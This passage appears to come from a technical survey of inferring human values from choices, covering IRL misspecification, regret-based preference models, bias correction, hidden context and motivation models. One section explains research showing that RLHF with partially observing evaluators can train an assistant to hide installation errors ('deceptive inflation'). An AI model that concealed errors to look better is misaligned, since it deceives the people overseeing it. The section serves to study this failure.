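The example uses potential shaping, which cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. It is also a worst case, since few programs would output rewards that large. Skalse and Abate note that some restrictions on the possible rewards remove the problem. In 2022 they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct policies.

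In their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach the less hopeful conclusion that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. They measure these errors as a distance between reward functions. Subtracting one function from the other would be a poor measure, because multiplying every reward by 100 creates a huge difference without changing any ranking of policies, while two reward functions with tiny values can be close together and rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the parts of each function that potentials and redistribution can change, and scale what remains to a standard size before measuring the distance. The result runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies alike.

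### When a better model gives better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, though they begin with a theorem that sounds just as bad. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and any record of someone doing it, a person's way of choosing can differ from the analyst's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still lead the analyst to a reward estimate whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. But the way of choosing used to prove this is contrived, because its probabilities differ from the model's at exactly the actions that happen to be in the record.

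To rule out such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less popular as a reward rises never becomes more popular again as it rises further. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

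The right-hand side is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities, $\pi^*$, and the assumed ones, $\tilde\pi$, in the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ is larger when choices respond more sharply to the rewards. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the model of how people choose is worthwhile.

The first test used simulated agents in small grids, where an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 point or go on past lava to a goal worth more. The analyst had to infer the goal's value. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others overvalued immediate rewards and stopped too soon. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the mismatch between the agent and the analyst's model of it.

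Ten people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's horizontal position from their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then built a series of choice models by mixing it in varying proportions with a near-optimal player. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model came closer to real play. The experimenters knew the true position because they had placed the pad, and the bias came from recordings of the players.

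Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits best, which is rarely true, and never establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues admit that even a simple navigation task can violate it. The two sets of results are still compatible, because only one number was unknown in each of these experiments, so 900-point rewards that nearly cancel could not arise. A slightly wrong choice model seems to do limited damage when the analyst already knows most of the reward function, but there is much less reason to expect this when the whole function is unknown.

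### Summed reward or regret

Inferring values from comparisons of behaviour also requires a choice model. Researchers usually assume that people comparing two short segments of behaviour tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

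They measure the quality of decisions by regret, the reward lost compared with acting optimally. When actions have certain outcomes, and leaving out discounting, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward one can still collect from state $s$. Both models put their quantity into the same logistic formula, so they differ only in what they count. Imagine a labeller comparing two of Ana's evenings, both starting rested, with her original rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. Cake earns 1 point more than fruit, so the summed-reward model predicts that the labeller prefers cake 73% of the time. Ending up sluggish costs 1.8 points from tomorrow, so the regret model predicts fruit 69% of the time.

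If labellers judge by regret but the analyst assumes they judge by summed reward, the reward the analyst infers for each step is actually $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which is $r$ with potential shaping that uses $V^*$ as the potential. In Ana's example, this inferred reward is 0.8 points lower for cake than for fruit in either state. That fits her old log but gives the wrong forecast for the cake that doesn't make her sluggish.

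Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model always identifies the best policies, while the summed-reward model can fail in three situations:

- **Labellers never make errors.** A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. Labellers rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The risk is worth taking only if the prize is 11.
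- **Tasks can end at different times.** Adding the same number to every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length. But if each step towards a goal costs 1 point and the analyst infers a gain of 1 point, the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever.
- **Segments contain a single step.** The discount factor then has no effect on the comparisons, so nobody can infer it from them. Developers who train language models on human comparisons typically use segments of this kind.

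The regret model achieves this by making a stronger assumption, that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour. To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values, played some rounds, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

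The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means it typically gave the answer people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the program had few comparisons to learn from. With larger sets, both models led to near-optimal driving, but summed reward did so only with extra comparisons that the researchers had collected to improve its results. Without them, it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

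This is decent evidence that people consider more than the total reward, but it is weaker evidence that they judge by regret in general, because the experimenters set the true reward and taught it to every participant in dollar terms. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how they are asked.

### Building a bias into the model

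The most direct fix is to build the bias into the planner, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did early on for false beliefs and short-sightedness in *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (2016). They chose the kinds of bias beforehand, and their program inferred from a person's choices which of these biases the person had and what the person wanted. They compared its conclusions with those of people who saw the same choices, not with a known reward.

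*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the bias from behaviour. It tests methods on a range of demonstrators in grid mazes with a known reward function. Each method's score is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner collects when it uses the inferred reward function. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper concludes that learning the bias is difficult without prior knowledge of it. This is to be expected, since behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward.

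When the reward is known, one can infer the bias instead. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road. Whether the driver notices an object depends on how useful that is, how much effort it takes, and the driver's habit of noticing or ignoring objects of that kind. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, might ignore ice and plan a route that would be good if there were none. An analyst who assumed that this driver noticed everything could easily conclude that the driver doesn't mind the risk of skidding into a parked car.

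Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits towards ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 trips by each. They fixed the rewards at 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 10 for hitting a cone and minus 100 for hitting a parked car. From the trips, the program estimated the strength of each habit well for cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses so many points that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually take notice of them, so the habit rarely affects the route. The method therefore has the most trouble with the biases that could matter most. Banerjee and colleagues also applied it to simulated drivers in real road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo.

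*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses human behaviour. Its model assumes that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that how far they look depends on the situation. The model trains several planners on one shared reward function, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps, and learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The researchers assumed the form of the bias in advance and estimated its size from the data.

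In one task, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road, and in another, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. On unseen road layouts and traffic scenarios, the new model's top prediction matched the person's action 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, up from 54.9% and 62.9% with ordinary adversarial IRL. These figures measure how well the model predicted people's actions, not whether the reward is right, since there was no true reward to compare against. The shared reward function was consistent with the one the ordinary method had learned, so the improvement seems to come mostly from a better planner.

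### Giving some choices less weight

An easier repair is to keep the Boltzmann formula and adjust $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ for every choice can't remove a repeated bias, because it only rescales the estimate. Using a separate $\beta$ for each person isn't always enough either. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL with a separate $\beta$ per person stays wrong by a fixed amount. They trace this error to maximum likelihood, which tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Their own method replaces the choice model with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behavior, and its error in the same cases can be arbitrarily small.

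Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary $\beta$ from one comparison to the next. They want to correct errors like the one in the Linda problem, a famous puzzle about an outspoken philosophy graduate. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A language model looks at the answer a labeller preferred and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The comparison then gets

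$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\tau - D)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how steeply it falls.

This can reverse a majority, but only if the language model assigns very different values of $\beta$ to the two kinds of answer. Suppose three of every four labellers prefer the biased answer. With $\beta = 1$ throughout, the reward model scores that answer 1.1 points higher. If the comparisons favouring the biased answer get a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the others get 0.9, the correct answer scores about 1.7 points higher. With 0.4 and 0.6, the biased answer still scores higher. The minority's $\beta$ has to be more than three times as large to overturn a three-to-one majority.

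Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to trigger known biases, one with 205 questions and the other with 30,000 test cases. Simulated labellers preferred the biased answer three times out of four by default. The kinds of bias were known beforehand, the language model estimated whether each preference showed one, and the correct answers came mostly from the question sets. The researchers report that chatbots trained this way chose biased answers significantly less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

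Many comparisons used to train chatbots have no correct answer, unlike questions such as the Linda problem. Horter and colleagues use a language model to judge each labeller's chosen answer as well as the question, so that someone who isn't fooled by a puzzle keeps full weight. But labellers then count most when its judgment matches their answers. Language models often pick up biases from human text, and the method could strengthen any biases the model has.

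### People who are still learning

An observer can also misread Ana's log because she hasn't yet found out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. In their model, the learner experiences a reward after each action, while an observer sees only the actions. The work is purely theoretical. They stipulate a true reward function and make general assumptions about how the learner improves, but they don't assume that the observer knows what the learner believes at any moment.

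One assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find the best action by always betting on the learner's latest choice. When there is only one situation to learn about, the observer's total loss is at most 1 point more than the upper limit on the learner's total loss. But no method can guarantee learning the sizes of the rewards, which perfect choices don't reveal either.

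Suppose Ana is choosing among ten flavours of yoghurt. The observer can learn more if she keeps making Boltzmann errors, choosing by the Boltzmann formula with her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the truth as she gains experience. The observer looks at how often she has picked each flavour so far and finds the rewards that would produce those shares. Her early picks distort the shares less and less, so the average error in the inferred rewards goes to zero. The observer needs to know $\beta$ and the sum of all the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, a similar guarantee for predicting her choice probabilities.

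Both guarantees depend on the learner eventually finding the option they like best. If Ana tries three of the ten flavours, likes lemon best and never opens the other seven, she may miss one she would like more. Her log from then on would look just like that of someone who had tried all ten and liked lemon best.

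## Beliefs and circumstances that a choice does not show

An observer who is wrong about what Ana believes can misjudge her values even when her choices are unbiased. Suppose being sluggish is 2 points worse for her than being rested, but she has never noticed that cake makes her sluggish the next day. She enjoys cake 1 point more than fruit, so with $\beta = 1$ she takes it on 73% of evenings. An analyst who knows how much she enjoys each dish, but assumes she also knows the consequences, wrongly concludes that she doesn't mind being sluggish. She would change her habits if someone told her about the connection.

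The analyst could try to infer her beliefs from her choices as well. This runs into a difficulty that decision theorists call state-dependent utility.

### Beliefs and utilities in a bet

The traditional way to measure someone's beliefs is to offer bets. Suppose Ana can have one of two vouchers for a slice of cake tomorrow, one valid if it rains and the other if it stays dry, and she is indifferent between them. Her indifference is consistent with different beliefs about rain. The obvious reading is that she gives rain a 50% chance and cake is worth 2 points to her in any weather, so each voucher has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. But she may instead think rain is only 25% likely and value cake at 4 points on wet days and 4/3 on dry ones. The vouchers then have expected utilities of $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ and $0.75 \times 4/3 = 1$.

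In general, she values a bet at

$$\sum_s p(s)\, u(s, x_s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability she gives to state $s$, $x_s$ is the prize she gets in that state, and $u(s, x_s)$ is what the prize is worth to her there. Her choices depend only on the products of probability and utility. An analyst can halve the probability of rain, double the utility of every prize in the rain, and make the opposite adjustment for dry weather, without changing any bet she would accept.

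The two readings lead to different advice once an assistant knows something Ana doesn't. Suppose a reliable forecast that she hasn't seen puts the chance of rain at 40%. The dry-weather voucher is then better for her under the first reading, by 1.2 points to 0.8, while the rain voucher is better under the second, by 1.6 to 0.8.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities from people's choices. He got a unique answer by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. His axioms require only that people rank the prizes the same way in every state, as Ana does if she always prefers cake to nothing. Bets alone can't test the further assumption that each prize has the same utility in every state.

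Other evidence can separate Ana's beliefs from her values. In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding people's preferences under hypothetical probabilities. If Ana would be indifferent between the vouchers when the chance of rain was 25%, cake must be worth three times as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. Her indifference today then shows that she believes the chance of rain is 25%. An analyst could learn the same from real choices she made after seeing a forecast, but only by assuming that she believed the forecast.

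### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system's work also rely on beliefs about what the system did. Unlimited Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories are enough to find the best policy, but only if the people comparing them see everything that happened. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what reinforcement learning from human feedback produces in such cases.

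In their model, an evaluator sees an observation $o$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which trajectory $s$ produced it, and compares expected total rewards under that belief. A developer who ignores this and uses the standard method will infer

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

where $G$ is the true total reward and $o(s)$ is what the evaluator sees when $s$ happens. Training on $G_{\text{obs}}$ rewards the system for how good its work looks.

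One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics software and can keep error messages out of the log. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because it is harder to fix, and not trying is worth 0. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, so the evaluator scores a silent log at −1. Installing openly is worth 1 point on average, and the evaluator scores it correctly. Installing with errors hidden is worth only 0.5 on average, but the evaluator's scores average 2.5, so the trained assistant hides its errors. It would stop only if the evaluator thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

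Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and it makes the evaluator overestimate its results more. The definition doesn't require intent. They call the opposite problem overjustification, where a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimates but earns less real reward. For example, an assistant might produce long logs that nobody wants to read, because a sceptical evaluator would take a short log to mean that it had done nothing. Similarly, a doctoral student might use the whole weekly meeting to prove that they worked last week, leaving no time to plan the week ahead.

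Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that doesn't also look best. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation. For the theorem, they assume a single evaluator with fixed rewards who follows the Boltzmann formula, which they regard as optimistic.

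A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believe could only partly correct for those beliefs. From the feedback, the developer could learn the average reward of the trajectories that an evaluator thinks could have produced an observation, but not the reward of each one. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so a reward function can fit the feedback perfectly even if it gives a large bonus to successes with the messages off and less to other successes. A system trained on that reward function would still hide its errors.

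Adding the same constant to every total reward affects neither the feedback nor the best policy. Any other change to the total rewards is undetectable from the feedback if some reward function on states could produce it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. In the example with the long logs, no other change meets both conditions, so the feedback determines the best policy. Where undetectable changes exist, they are more serious than potential shaping because they can alter which policy is best.

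Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases. They attribute one of those three successes to luck because the feedback was ambiguous. When the feedback is unambiguous, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But a developer would need a belief model for each evaluator, and nobody has beliefs about the complete state of a large computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features they care about, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) builds its belief models around such features.

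### Pooling answers from different people

The person choosing often knows something the learner doesn't. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the labeller's identity, their mood, or the instructions they were following. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom are from well-off families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

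Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry score per option to pooled answers ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that, in this setting, ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The reason lies in how the fit works. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and suppose the data cover every pair equally often. The likelihood is highest when, for each option, the predicted wins equal the observed ones:

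$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more observed wins.

Suppose 100 people rank Ana's three dishes. Sixty put cake first, then fruit, then yoghurt, and the other forty put fruit first, then yoghurt, then cake.

| | Against cake | Against fruit | Against yoghurt | Average |
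|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fruit | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Yoghurt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Cake beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but fruit has the highest average and gets the highest score, about 0.3 above cake. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer fruit to cake, but only 40% do. If nobody had asked about yoghurt, cake would have come first. The sixty who prefer cake could also make cake win by all falsely claiming to like yoghurt better than fruit, which would lower fruit's average to 40%. Majority preferences across the group can also form cycles, but the fitted scores still put the options in a single order.

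The averages also ignore how much people care. The forty would make the same comparisons whether they found cake slightly dull or were allergic to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for an option with its percentile among all the options, then averaging over people. A strong preference therefore counts for little more than a mild one that puts the option in the same place. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average utility when hidden factors shift each option's utility independently and with the same distribution. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because income affects one kind of answer far more than the rest. Giving strong feelings more weight isn't always an improvement,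 though, since it would also give people with extreme views more influence.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer and predicts that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that something outside the data affects how people judge that answer. Another version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

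Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, in which labellers judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's training data didn't include which standard applied to each pair. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method did detect that information was missing.

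They then used prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers to check how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. An ordinary model trained on both halves did so for 25% of the prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range reduced this to 13% in the version with evenly spaced scores and 20% in the other, with only a slight loss in judging helpfulness. Without this cautious scoring, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 32% and 31%. The improvement therefore comes from penalising answers with a wide range, which works when the hidden disagreement is about harm. In the Pell Grant example, the same penalty would lower the score of the answer people disagree about, which some students need. The test covered only the scores, not a chatbot trained on them.

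### Telling disagreement from noise

A wide range of scores doesn't show whether people differ or are just unsure. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study anonymous comparisons in which everyone has to choose one of two answers in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. If labellers split evenly, each may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or all may be guessing without a preference. The data are the same in all three cases, but a developer might want to average out the noise in the first, build different versions for different users in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

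Asking each person the same question twice and letting people decline to choose would together distinguish these cases. When asked twice, firm labellers never contradict themselves, although two of them chosen at random disagree half the time. Waverers disagree with themselves as often as with each other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which people disagree with each other exceeds the rate at which they disagree with themselves by exactly half the variance in people's settled leanings, with the two answers coded as +1 and −1. Letting people decline shows how many have no preference. Both changes are needed, because asking twice does not separate waverers from guessers, and letting people decline does not separate firm labellers from waverers.

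They checked these results only on simulated data. The first change also depends on people answering afresh each time, because someone who wavers but remembers and repeats their earlier answer would look firm.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how widely people differ in the strength of their preference between two answers. A broad class of standard estimators can't learn this variation from anonymous comparisons, but pairs of comparisons from the same person are enough. Another approach is to assume there are few kinds of people. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, models inconsistent choices as imperfect attempts to satisfy a small number of preferences, and looks for the explanation with the fewest preferences and the fewest unexplained choices.

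Offering a third option can also reveal that a population contains people with different preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025) that one pairwise choice from each person can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, however many people answer. Suppose half of a group likes sweetness and half dislikes it equally strongly. The group then splits evenly between any two cakes, just as it would if nobody cared about sweetness.

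Now let each person pick from three cakes with sweetness levels of 1, 0 and −1. If nobody cares, each cake gets a third of the choices. If half the group gains 2 points per unit of sweetness and half loses 2, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ predicts that the middle cake's share is

$$\frac{1}{e^{2} + 1 + e^{-2}} \approx 12\%.$$

People on both sides avoid the middle option, so the share of people who choose it shows that the group is divided. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and others. Under this theorem, one choice among at least three options from each of infinitely many people is enough to identify the full distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that these features vary enough, and that the options people see don't depend on their preferences. Many varied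 pairwise choices by the same person would also work, but the number required grows with the number of weights in the reward function.

*Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*, by Sher, Fox and colleagues, considers people choosing from different menus. When the analyst doesn't describe the products by their features, the data give only upper and lower bounds on how common each ranking of the products is.

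In practice, the gain from a third option was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and recorded one choice from each user. Their program alternates between guessing each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best-matching model predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly after training on choices between two options. After training on choices among three, it predicted 58% correctly for both. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. When the true types were known during training, accuracy was between 71% and 77%. A developer who can release only one model can combine the separate ones so that the worst-off group loses as little as possible. On survey answers from four countries, the largest loss to any group was 1.7 with this method,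 compared with 3.2 with ordinary direct preference optimisation.

### Matching the person's picture of the world

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that a person and a program may divide the world into different things, even if the person reasons perfectly. So far we have assumed that they divide it the same way. Ana wants her friends to be happy, but she never observes their happiness and has to infer it from faces and messages. Their happiness is a latent variable, a quantity in her model of the world that she can only estimate. Still, she wouldn't be satisfied by a program that only made her friends look happy to her. To help her, a program has to find what in its own model corresponds to the variable in hers.

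Sometimes a person values something that has no counterpart in a more accurate model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. In a more ordinary case, Ana might eat fruit because she thinks it clears toxins from her blood. If the program's better model of nutrition contains no such toxins, the program can't check how many are left. It could aim for healthy blood tests or for Ana feeling well, or it could drop the goal, and these options lead to different meals.

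People asked to rank possible worlds directly would have to judge from pictures or descriptions, because nobody can inspect a whole world. Wentworth imagines people giving low rankings to worlds where the pictures include mass graves, and a program that learns from this that they want killings kept out of the news. This is the same failure as the assistant that hides its errors. Asking people to rank the program's actions instead requires them to foresee the consequences, and some actions may not fit their concepts, as genetic engineering would not fit a medieval farmer's. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* adds that even a perfect model of human judgement would not be enough, because searching for the option people rate highest finds what looks good to them, even if it isn't good.

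Behaviour also can't show how much people value things their choices never affect. Ana may care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet or influence, but her log would be the same if she didn't. A program therefore has to predict most of what people care about from the small part that their actions show, which De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

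The program will therefore make Ana's mistakes about nutrition if it plans with her model of the world, but some of what she values may have no meaning in its own model. Wentworth thinks at least some concepts can be matched between the two models. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien would find it useful to notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one.

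In a comment on the post, a reader replies that a general method of matching models may be unnecessary, because how to translate a person's values depends on that person. The program could learn Ana's beliefs as well as her values and plan with both. If she would trust the program's model after seeing the evidence for it, a program that reasoned from her starting beliefs would come to rely on it too. If she wouldn't, the program shouldn't act on that model without her knowledge. People's actual beliefs are often badly wrong, so the reader suggests using the beliefs they would endorse on reflection, including their views on what to do when something they valued turns out not to exist. Wentworth finds this persuasive and leans towards seeing the problem as deciding when a person should defer to the program's model.

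This makes beliefs subject to the same kind of normative assumption as values, since someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection. If Ana learned that there are no toxins, she might keep eating fruit because it makes her feel well, or she might go back to cake. Her log covers only the time when she believed in the toxins, so it doesn't show which she would do.

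## Formal models of human motivation

The methods described so far infer a reward function from Ana's choices without explaining why any dish is rewarding to her. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to explain this with equations for effort, hunger, curiosity and craving. An analyst with a correct equation for what motivates people would have much less to guess from Ana's log. Some of these equations explain things that a fixed list of rewards can't, such as why she turns down a second dinner. They are much less useful for deciding which of the things that motivate her she also values.

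### Expectancy, value and delay

The oldest formulas multiply how much a person wants an outcome by how likely they think they are to get it:

$$M = E \times V,$$

where $M$ is motivation, $E$ is expectancy and $V$ is value. If either is zero, so is the product, and a student who is sure of failing won't revise however much she wants the degree. In 1957 John Atkinson added that success feels better when the task is hard. He set the value of success at $1 - P$, where $P$ is the chance of succeeding, so motivation is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This is highest at 50%, and people who care about achievement should therefore prefer tasks of medium difficulty.

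Piers Steel and Cornelius König added delay in 2006. In its simplest form, their temporal motivation theory is

$$M = \frac{E \times V}{Z + \Gamma D},$$

where $D$ is the delay before the outcome, $\Gamma$ is the person's sensitivity to delay, and $Z$ is a constant that keeps the result finite when there is no delay. Suppose $Z$ and $\Gamma$ are both 1 and Ana counts in days. Cake gives her a pleasure worth 3 tonight, while fruit leaves her feeling rested tomorrow, which is worth 5. If she is certain of both, cake scores 3 tonight and fruit scores $5/2 = 2.5$, so she takes the cake. The evening before, cake scores $3/2 = 1.5$ and fruit scores $5/3 \approx 1.67$, so she would order the fruit. An ordinary discount factor can't produce this reversal, because an extra day shrinks both rewards by the same proportion. Here it halves the score for cake and takes only a third off the score for fruit.

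The formula explains why Ana orders fruit in advance but picks cake on the day, two options that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion left unranked. It doesn't settle which choice is better for her. As with Ana's bets on the weather, choices also can't separate expectancy from value. A student who doesn't revise may doubt that she can pass or may not care about the degree. Psychologists usually separate the two by asking people to rate each one, but ratings are a different kind of evidence from choices.

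### Reward as the relief of a need

In these formulas, the value of a dish is still something the analyst has to supply. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the state of the body. They describe that state by variables such as blood glucose and temperature, written $h_i$, each with an ideal level or set point $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance from the set points,

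$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m},$$

and the reward for an outcome that changes the variables by $K$ is the amount by which it reduces the drive, $r = D(H) - D(H+K)$.

Suppose there is only one variable, Ana's energy level, with a set point of 10 and both exponents equal to 1. A snack raises it by 3. At level 6 the snack takes her from 4 below the set point to 1 below, so its reward is 3. At level 9 it takes her from 1 below to 2 above, so its reward is −1. An analyst who had seen only the choices she made when hungry would infer a reward of 3 and expect her to accept the snack even when she is nearly full and would be better off without it.

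If the log mixes the two conditions without recording them, the estimate is wrong for both. With $\beta = 1$ in the Boltzmann formula, Ana accepts the snack 95% of the time at level 6 and 27% of the time at level 9. If each condition occurs on half the evenings, she accepts it 61% of the time overall, and the fitted reward is 0.45. An assistant that used this number would keep offering food to someone who had eaten enough. Making her energy level part of the state fixes this, but then the analyst has to measure it.

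With larger exponents, where $n > m > 1$, the model reproduces two familiar facts about appetite. Food is worth more to a hungrier animal, and a strong need reduces the value of everything that doesn't satisfy it. For example, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a snack that halves Ana's 2-unit food shortage is worth 3 if she isn't thirsty, but only about 0.46 if she is also 4 units short of water. The snack therefore has no fixed value, even for one level of hunger.

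Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising discounted reward in this model is the same as minimising discounted deviation from the set points. In discrete steps, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

Ana can't change her starting point $D_0$, so the plan with the most reward is the one that keeps her closest to the set points. Without discounting, only the starting and final states would count, and a plan that nearly starved her on the way would be as good as any other that ended in the same state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this as a reason animals discount the future.

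Under the same equation, a reward for reducing the deviation and a penalty for the deviation itself differ only by potential shaping, so nobody can tell from Ana's behaviour whether she eats because relief is pleasant or because hunger is unpleasant.

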